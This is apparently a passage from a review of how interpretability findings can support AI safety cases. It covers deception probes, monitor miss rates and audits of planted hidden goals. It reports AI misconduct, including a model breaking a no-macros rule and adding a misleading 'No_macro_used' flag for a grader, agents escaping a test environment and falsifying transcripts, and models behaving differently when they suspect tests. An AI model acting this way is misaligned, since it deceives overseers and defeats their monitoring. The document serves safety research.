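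One can reply that tracing and editing test different things, because a new weight can override a fact before or after the point where the model normally retrieves it. This defends tracing well as a way to find where information passes through, but it means we can no longer infer where a fact is stored from a successful edit. In 2024, Guo and colleagues got more robust edits by choosing components based on a detailed account of how models look up facts, so knowing the mechanism can still help with editing.

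Evidence from other methods supports part of the original picture. In 2023, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens and found that models gather facts about a subject at its last token, and later attention layers extract the one needed for the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words that determine which fact is needed come after "Jordan", so at that token the model retrieves both "basketball" and "Chicago". *R-lens*, which introduces an improved version of the Jacobian lens, reports that "basketball" appears at "Jordan" as early as the fourth layer. The lens doesn't add noise or change any weights, so it avoids the main weaknesses of tracing and editing.

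### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers had trained probes on language models for years before anyone used them to look for lies. Barez and colleagues date the main wave of such studies to 2016 to 2019, when they mostly looked for grammatical properties. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on true and false statements about one subject, such as cities, and found that the probes often worked on statements about other subjects. Adding the direction a probe had learned to a Llama model's activations could make the model treat false statements as true, so the direction affected the model's answers as well as predicting them.

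A model can represent a statement as false without deceiving anyone, so in 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on deceptive behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on simple cases, such as pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic ones, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. In the realistic cases, the probes ranked a deceptive reply above an honest one between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the time. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies.

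This is a test of transfer, and the results are impressive. But the deceptive replies may differ from the ordinary chat in subject as well as honesty, which would raise the score of a probe that detects talk about deception rather than deception itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues didn't consider the probes good enough to be a robust defence. Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues assembled *Liars' Bench*, a dataset of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. Existing detectors, including probes, consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone, where a developer would most want to look inside the model.

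Defenders of probes can answer that a monitor only has to flag enough bad behaviour in the setting where the developer uses it, even if it doesn't detect deception as philosophers define it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda called probes "really simple, really boring" and said that they work. This defence is fair if the developer has measured the monitor's errors in that setting, but it doesn't support the claim that a model which passes the probe has no intention to deceive.

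### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a prediction Google DeepMind's interpretability team made about sparse autoencoders seems to have been largely false. The team reasoned that if an autoencoder's latents match the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks, and a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should cope better with unfamiliar inputs than one that can pick up any pattern in the activations.

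In its main test, published in March 2025, the team trained probes to detect harmful requests and then tried them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder latents did well on familiar prompts but worse on the new ones, even after the team trained the autoencoders further on chat data. In the same year, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce examples and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove a model's knowledge of a subject.

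Results on steering a model's text with latents are more mixed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models and scored each for how well descriptions predicted its latents and how well the latents steered. A good steering score required text that expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and stayed fluent. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that in a random pair of these autoencoders, the one with the better descriptions also steers better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

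Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by an average of 52.5 per cent over the best earlier selection method. The result weakens the general claim that autoencoders can't steer models, since part of the problem was the choice of latents. But among the latents selected this way, how well a latent steered the model no longer correlated with how well it could be described. A developer therefore still has little reason to expect a latent with a convincing label to control the model.

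All these comparisons involve concepts that the researchers named in advance, which favors probes. In 2025, Peng and colleagues argued that autoencoders should instead be used to discover unknown concepts, which probes can't do because they need labels. This is currently the strongest argument for autoencoders, and the DeepMind team agrees that they are useful for discovery. Researchers can then test the discovered concepts with probes.

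The results contributed to the move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which Nanda described in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's team now prefers problems with measurable results. It regretted spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity, because nobody knew what a slightly better score would let them do.

When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, apparently because it recognised them as tests. The rate was about 8 per cent after researchers subtracted a single direction associated with that recognition. They didn't need a dictionary of features to do this, but someone still has to rule out that the edit itself caused some of the misaligned behaviour.

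One critic responded to the announcement by arguing that demanding near-term practical results will steer people away from important discoveries, whose uses nobody can foresee. That may be true of science in general, but it is a weaker defence of sparse autoencoders, because the team had made a definite prediction about them and it failed.

### Similar representations in different models

A representation is less likely to be an accident of one training run if unrelated models arrive at it too. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world. They tested it on about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, they listed the ten pictures that a vision model represented most similarly to the picture and the ten captions that a language model represented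 most similarly to the caption, then counted how many pictures on the first list had their captions on the second.

Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only about 0.16, or between one and two of the ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

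Some of the apparent convergence came from the measuring methods. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in 2026 that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are wider or deeper. They shuffled the pairings between the two models' inputs to find the score each measure gives when there is no correspondence. After they corrected for this baseline, most of the convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, even between vision and language models, so a narrower version of the convergence hypothesis passed the test.

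*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) reports that the directions the Jacobian lens assigns to words in language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. Video models align in the same way. For example, one model might represent "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0.8, 0.6), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn makes the two sets match because the angle between the words is the same in both models.

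Similar geometry across two models would be a stronger result than a few shared neighbours. But the models can agree because the people who made their training data share habits of naming and photographing things. Those habits plausibly reflect the world for cats and dogs, but less plausibly for "deception". Similar geometry also doesn't show that two models use a concept for the same purpose. A developer can use a feature from one model as a hypothesis about the next, but then has to test it there.

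### A workspace inside Claude

Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that a few contents at a time become available to all of them. Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes these contents as the ones people can report, control and reason with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that Claude has something similar and that the Jacobian lens gives access to it. The claim is about what the representations do, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

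The researchers' best evidence comes from questions with an unstated middle step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

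Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than swapping "8" for "6", as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then counts its legs. If the direction for "spider" instead contained a little of "8", and the animal swap worked by changing the answer directly, both swaps should work in the same layers.

A more general worry is circularity. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so we would expect those directions to influence what the model reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. This objection applies less to the results on reasoning. The lens finds the direction for "ant" by its average effect on the word "ant", which does not guarantee that the direction will produce "6".

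The researchers also represented each middle step without the lens, by averaging activations over various prompts that implied it. They then separated out the part of this average that a few lens directions could express, which held 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 cases. Swapping the rest of the average did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens readings fixed.

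Other experiments tested whether the model uses these directions for some tasks and not others. In one, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the model's internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token across many layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. The researchers also removed random directions as a control.

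The evidence that the model makes these contents available to many processes is weaker. If it does, replacing "France" with "China" among them should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. This happened in some examples, but across several subjects only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

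Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They are well placed to judge whether the functions match, though they have a stake in the theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation of the lens's results. They show that it favours directions whose effects persist and grow coherently through the layers, and that this preference explains earlier results whether or not there is a workspace. The two accounts are compatible because a workspace would need such directions, but other designs might need them too.

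### Replications and the empty early layers

Before Anthropic's global workspace paper came out, Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports broadly similar phenomena and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory strong. But swapping concepts changed the model's reports only weakly, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so the team couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that the Claude experiments had excluded. The team suspected that its questions were too easy or that it had made mistakes, and that Qwen might be less capable of such reasoning. These explanations are reasonable, but the timing result in Claude still needs a clean outside replication.

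Other tests compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that Minerva-7B, an Italian model, represented but didn't give. In the supposed workspace layers, the Jacobian lens found such answers on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. All four disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens, but if the lenses were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same lens one time in eight. A post called *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. The logit lens predicted the model's next word better in all 11 layers tested in the small version and in 22 of 23 in the medium one, and it also did better on later words. The post's author is a self-described beginner, GPT-2 is old and tiny, the logit lens works unusually well on it, and the test didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps. The result does show that the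 Jacobian lens isn't better everywhere.

A reader of the review ran a null test and posted the results as a comment. On a model with a known hidden behaviour, the lens detected the behaviour with a score of 0.746, where 0.5 is chance. A simple count of words in the transcript scored 0.690, and the lens didn't beat that by the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs without the behaviour, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter called this chance, but the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 excludes 0.5, so something other than the behaviour probably raised the score slightly.

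Gurnee and colleagues took the end of the noisy early layers as the start of the workspace, a claim that has already needed correction. They also warned that the lens might be failing to read content in those early layers, and *R-lens* shows that this failure explains at least part of the noise. The revised lens treats certain factors as constants when it works backwards through the network, which keeps errors from building up. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the original lens showed it only at layer 14. The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

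The early readings also matter to the models' answers. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy more than removing the original lens's directions did. Ayonrinde and Lindsey made the same change in their own revision of the lens in October. The apparent emptiness of the early layers was therefore largely an artifact of the original lens.

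The boundary may still be real, because Gurnee and colleagues also tested it without the lens. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they jumped from one country to the other when the blend crossed a threshold. This fits the theory's prediction of an all-or-nothing commitment when something enters the workspace. But a series of nonlinear layers can sharpen a distinction without a workspace, so the jump is better evidence for a change in processing than for the theory's account of it.

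### How strong a claim each finding supports

The table grades each finding by the strongest claim that the evidence supports: presence, effect ("causally relevant"), content or mechanism.

| Finding | Strongest claim supported | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy repeated patterns | Full mechanism in small models | In large models, the evidence is less complete |
| Induction heads explain most in-context learning | Causally relevant for part of it | Other heads matter more for tasks with worked examples |
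| A direction controls refusal | Causally relevant, and partly content-specific | Several directions work, and harmfulness is separate from refusal |
| Models retrieve facts at the subject's last token | Causally relevant | Tracing doesn't predict where edits work |
| Probes detect truth | Causally relevant in some models | Transfer to new kinds of statement is uneven |
| Probes detect deception | Present in the settings tested | Probes miss some kinds of lie |
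| Sparse autoencoder latents match a model's concepts | Present in general, and content-specific for a few well-tested latents | A good description doesn't predict usefulness |
| Different models have similar representations | Present, mainly as shared neighbours | Similar geometry doesn't show similar use |
| The Jacobian lens reveals unspoken steps in reasoning | Content-specific in several Claude models | Outside replication is partial |
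| These steps belong to a global workspace | Causally relevant for flexible reasoning | Evidence for wide availability is mixed, and other accounts fit |

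## Using a finding in a safety case

Even a well-supported finding about a model's internals becomes a reason to release the model only once someone connects it to a claim about what the model will do in use. A safety case sets out that connection so that other people can look for faults in it. Six industries in the UK already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the format to AI. In this version, a developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 per cent, and an evaluator, such as a regulator, judges the argument.

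Imagine a company with an AI agent that writes software, tests it and reports the results. The company worries that the agent will sometimes know that a test failed and report that it passed. Its safety case might contain:

- a claim, that an alarm will go off whenever the agent knowingly reports a failed test as passed;
- an argument, that the agent represents the failure internally while it writes the false report, so a monitor that reads its activations can detect this;
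- evidence, such as the monitor's results on past reports;
- assumptions, for example that the monitor runs on every job and that nobody retrains the agent without testing the monitor again;
- defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any of the above.

A false report that set off no alarm would refute the claim itself. If the company discovered that the monitor reacts to the word "failed", the test results would no longer support the claim, though it might still be true. Wrong labels, poor controls and artifacts mostly weaken a safety case in this second way, by removing a reason to think the model is safe without showing that it is dangerous.

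Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, based mainly on tests of what it can do. A control argument is that restrictions and monitoring, such as the coding agent's monitor, would stop the AI from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI won't do serious harm, even though it could. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

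Interpretability could contribute most to trustworthiness arguments. For these, the developer may have to show that the model won't start misbehaving when it gets a good opportunity, or that it internally represents its planned actions as harmless. Good behaviour in tests can't establish either. Clymer and colleagues rated the interpretability argument strong for the confidence it might eventually give, but weak to moderate for practicality. One of the three arguments they rated highest overall relies on the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

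That alternative has since become less dependable. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore need internal evidence more than they did in 2024, but this greater need doesn't strengthen the evidence. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches arguments against the risk that a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Each argument requires several assumptions, and scientists don't agree on what evidence would validate them.

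### Showing presence and arguing absence

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, so that someone argues against the system as a prosecutor would. Evidence that a harmful state is present belongs in the risk case, and one well-tested example can be enough. If the company confirms that its agent represented a test as failed while writing "all tests passed", that finding stands even if the agent's other reports were honest.

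The safety case often needs evidence of absence, which is much harder to get. A clean result counts only to the extent that the method would have caught the state. For that, the tested inputs have to produce the state, the instrument has to register it, and somebody has to recognise it in the output:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{active}) \times P(\text{registered} \mid \text{active}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{registered})$$

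If the three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the method detects an existing state only 65 per cent of the time, although no single step looks bad.

Searches can fail at the first step even when the material is plain text. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the gap while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The second search is much better evidence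 of absence than the first, mainly because of what it covered.

### How developers use internal readings now

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

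An attribution graph, the kind of diagram that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas prompt, confirmed part of this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, and the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's. This is good support for the account of where 491 came from, but much weaker support for the conclusion about intent, because the graph traced the number and did not show whether the model had a plan.

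In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found a training transcript in which the model had been told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Its written output gave no explanation, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. The variable is misleading whatever the model's reason for adding it, so those descriptions are evidence only about the motive. The follow-up experiments used Opus 4.6 and a simpler task, so they are stronger evidence that the instrument works in general than that this reading of Mythos Preview is correct.

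Developers also want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the transcript if the description of any of these tokens mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The share of flagged transcripts rose when the researchers steered the model towards this suspicion and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

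In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the instrument flagged fewer transcripts than a plain reading of the text did. Sampling probably explains much of this. If signs of suspicion appear on 1 per cent of tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will contain none of them 61 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested. A developer can reasonably use a positive reading to show that a test has a problem, but a reading of zero doesn't show that the test is sound.

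Investigators have also begun to use interpretability after incidents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the scope of a cybersecurity exercise, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs. Lindsey cites the company's investigations of this and the earlier incidents as a reason the interpretability team now focuses on present-day safety, because such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

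Investigators don't always have that option. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the inquiry that followed when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Internal readings would have been valuable because the agents had tampered with the written record.

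Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey, whose team perhaps has the most to gain from a bolder claim, wrote in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Auditing a model with a planted goal

Researchers can test whether an audit can uncover a hidden goal by training a model to have one and asking auditors to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had created for this purpose. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to potentially harmful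 ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original exercise. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Finding the chocolate was not enough. The researchers varied the tools and the data that the agents could search:

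| Training data available to the agent | With the natural language autoencoder | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Could find the hidden goal | No reliable improvement |
| The invented documents and other early training data | No benefit, because searching the data was enough | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data | More successful than without it | No reliable improvement |

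In successful runs without training data, the agent typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions that called this a known reward model bias. In earlier work on this model, success had depended on access to the training data. Agents did well with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one that hadn't been trained on them, so they may have used the autoencoder mainly to search the documents.

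Agents with only the early data did better than agents with all of it. The agents apparently assumed that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so those with all the data searched the later stages and overlooked the early documents that explained it. Kuhn's Aristotelian measured the wrong things about the pendulum for a similar reason. Giving auditors more access doesn't guarantee that they will look in the right place.

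The exercise is encouraging for natural language autoencoders, but the researchers had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. The team used that depth for its other quantitative tests, and an auditor who kept to it without knowing where to look would probably have missed the goal. The grading could also have helped, since the researchers changed an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had a fair reason, but the change means the results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

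### Twenty detections in twenty cases

Suppose auditors examine 20 models with planted goals and find all 20. If the method's true miss rate is *m*, the probability of this perfect score is $(1-m)^{20}$. To get the highest miss rate that is compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

So a method that misses about one hidden goal in seven would still find 20 out of 20 about one time in 20. Tighter limits need many more cases:

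| Planted cases | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation treats the cases as independent samples of the kind of goal the developer is worried about. If a team made its 20 models with only four training recipes, and models from the same recipe are equally hard to audit, it has in effect run four tests. The limit is then 53 per cent.

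A method with a miss rate of 14 per cent can still be useful. Say a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the audit wrongly accuses 10 per cent of innocent models. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden goal is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.14}{0.05 \times 0.14 + 0.95 \times 0.90} \approx 0.008$$

or 0.8 per cent. If the method misses half of all naturally occurring goals, however, the probability is still 2.8 per cent. A hidden goal needn't lead to a catastrophe, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a threshold of 0.1 per cent, but they show how much depends on a miss rate that nobody has measured.

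Planted goals could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The Haiku model had read documents that named and explained its goal, so it already had a concept of the goal that an interpretability tool could detect. A goal that developed gradually from many small rewards might not match any concept in the model or any term the auditor knows. But researchers had also trained the Haiku model to conceal its goal, and a natural goal might be less well hidden. Planting goals in several different ways, by teams that don't tell the auditors how they did it, would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

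### Three proposed standards

Three proposals from 2026 set out what interpretability researchers should have to show. The most detailed comes from Barez and colleagues, who want to score every method on five properties:

- faithfulness, or whether the importance that a method assigns to a component matches what happens when someone intervenes on it;
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for;
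- stability across random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts;
- causal validity, which combines necessity, sufficiency and specificity;
- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people to predict the model's behaviour or correct its errors.

The protocol has five steps. Researchers first define the model, layers, behaviour and success criteria. They then choose baselines, such as random directions and single neurons, and run the method with varied seeds and settings. Finally, they measure all five properties and report the results for each, including failures and unexplained behaviour.

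Completeness deserves the most attention in a safety case. If intervening on a set of components has a meaningful effect on 70 of 100 prompts that produce a behaviour, the behaviour may arise by another route on the other 30, and a monitor on those components could miss it. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. That may be enough for a scientific explanation but fall far short of showing that nothing else contributes to the behaviour. They acknowledge that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

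Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form, but she can't tell from such data whether it responds to doctors or to men. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but may not be if the neuron responds to men. To find out which it is, she has to use sentences unlike the training data, such as one about a female doctor.

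Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, judge research by whether it leads to decisions people would not otherwise have made. They ask how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they have tested its benefits. Their checklist has researchers define a problem and an audience, propose an action, carry it out and test it in realistic conditions. The action should then beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across settings and seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact. Beating the alternatives is demanding, because prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did on a benchmark they cite.

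Each standard leaves a gap that another partly fills. A merged latent for red triangles could be reproducible, as Lee and colleagues require, and still be an artifact. Orgad and colleagues hold that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects the model and not the analysis, but Meng and colleagues' edits to facts worked even in layers where tracing had found little. Barez and colleagues' five measurements would reveal some of these problems, yet a method could do well on all of them and still have an error rate too high for its intended use. Only the threshold stated in the safety case determines what rate is low enough.

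The broad agreement among the three proposals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Barez is an author of all three and Lee of two.

### Confirming one claim independently

A developer who wants an outsider to accept a finding needs a prediction fixed in advance, a second method with different assumptions, null and planted controls, outside investigators with access to the model, and evidence from behaviour or training data. To see what this involves, return to the imaginary coding agent. The company has found a direction, *D*, that separates 200 knowing false reports from 200 honest ones with 96 per cent accuracy, and it has built its monitor on *D*. It counts a false report as "knowing" if the agent had already read the failed result. The company could confirm the claim as follows:

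| Requirement | Test for the coding agent | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fixed in advance | Before collecting new reports, state that *D* will flag at least 95% of knowing false reports, at most 1% of honest ones, and no more innocent mistakes than honest reports | *D* also flags false reports by agents that never saw the result |
| Method with different assumptions | Patch in activations from a run in which the test passed, at the point where the agent reads the result | The agent now believes the test passed, but *D* stays active |
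| Null and planted controls | Repeat the search for *D* with shuffled labels, and train agents to lie about tests in several different ways | Shuffled labels give similar accuracy, or *D* misses some of the planted liars |
| Outside investigators | Give them the weights, the activations and the failed experiments, and let them choose new jobs | They find a kind of job on which the monitor fails |
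| Behaviour or training data | Compare the agent's reports with the actual test logs, and look for training episodes that rewarded false reports | The logs reveal false reports that set off no alarm |

The prediction about innocent mistakes is the most informative one in the table. A direction that detects false statements or an unusual style of report would flag them, but one that tracks the agent's knowledge of the failure would not. *D* should not activate on honest reports of failed tests either. If it does, it represents the failure rather than its concealment.

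Outside investigators need access as well as skill. METR couldn't query the model in the OpenAI case, so it couldn't have tested a claim about that model's activations. Providing access can also reveal problems by chance. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, with whom it had already announced plans for an independent review in *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026). Such reviews are most useful if the investigators can publish results that the company dislikes.

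Suppose the monitor now flags 291 of 300 new false reports, and the null and planted controls give the expected results. The prediction has succeeded, but the original claim that an alarm will go off "whenever" the agent lies is false, because the monitor missed nine reports. The outside team then finds that the monitor flags only 22 of 40 false reports on jobs that last more than a day. The agent's record of the failure may fade, or it may take a different form in long texts. The company can correct the safety case without knowing the cause. It can restrict the agent to shorter jobs and claim that the monitor catches about 97 per cent of knowingly false reports on the kinds of job tested, but it still can't claim that the agent is honest.

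### When interpretability is one layer among several

Few published findings would pass all five tests, but there is a good case for using some that don't. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the field's practical successes to a useful but highly incomplete understanding of models. Its lead author, Neel Nanda, doesn't see a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. If Nanda is right, a developer who waits for such an understanding will never use interpretability.

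A developer with several safeguards can rely less on each one. Suppose a program that compares reports with test logs misses 10 per cent of the coding agent's false reports, and the monitor on *D* misses 30 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, only 3 per cent of false reports get past both. If the monitor instead misses 80 per cent of the false reports that the program misses, 8 per cent get past both, which is still fewer than the 10 per cent that would get past the program alone. The developer needs to measure the monitor's performance on the cases that its other safeguards miss, and to check that it can handle the false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 honest reports.

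Imperfect safeguards also have to be running to be useful. Henry quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, which states that the company's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running at the time. A developer makes a poor choice by spending months perfecting an internal monitor while leaving a simpler one unused.

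Some people argue that catastrophic risks justify a looser standard of evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the search for language in apes, rejects this because adjusting an assessment to the stakes invites groupthink and confirmation bias. The paper is right that the stakes shouldn't affect what people believe, but people can act on a belief they don't consider proven. If delaying a release costs £1 million and could prevent £500 million of harm, the delay is worthwhile when the probability of that harm is above 0.2 per cent. A suspicious reading of a model's internals could easily justify a delay even if it doesn't show that the model is scheming.

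The same reasoning does not justify removing a safeguard because an internal reading showed no problem. Adding a weak monitor to existing safeguards can do little harm beyond the resources it uses, provided that nobody relaxes those safeguards because of it. But if a developer replaces a safeguard with the monitor, the safety case depends partly on the monitor's miss rate, and the developer has to meet the full standard of evidence for the monitor.
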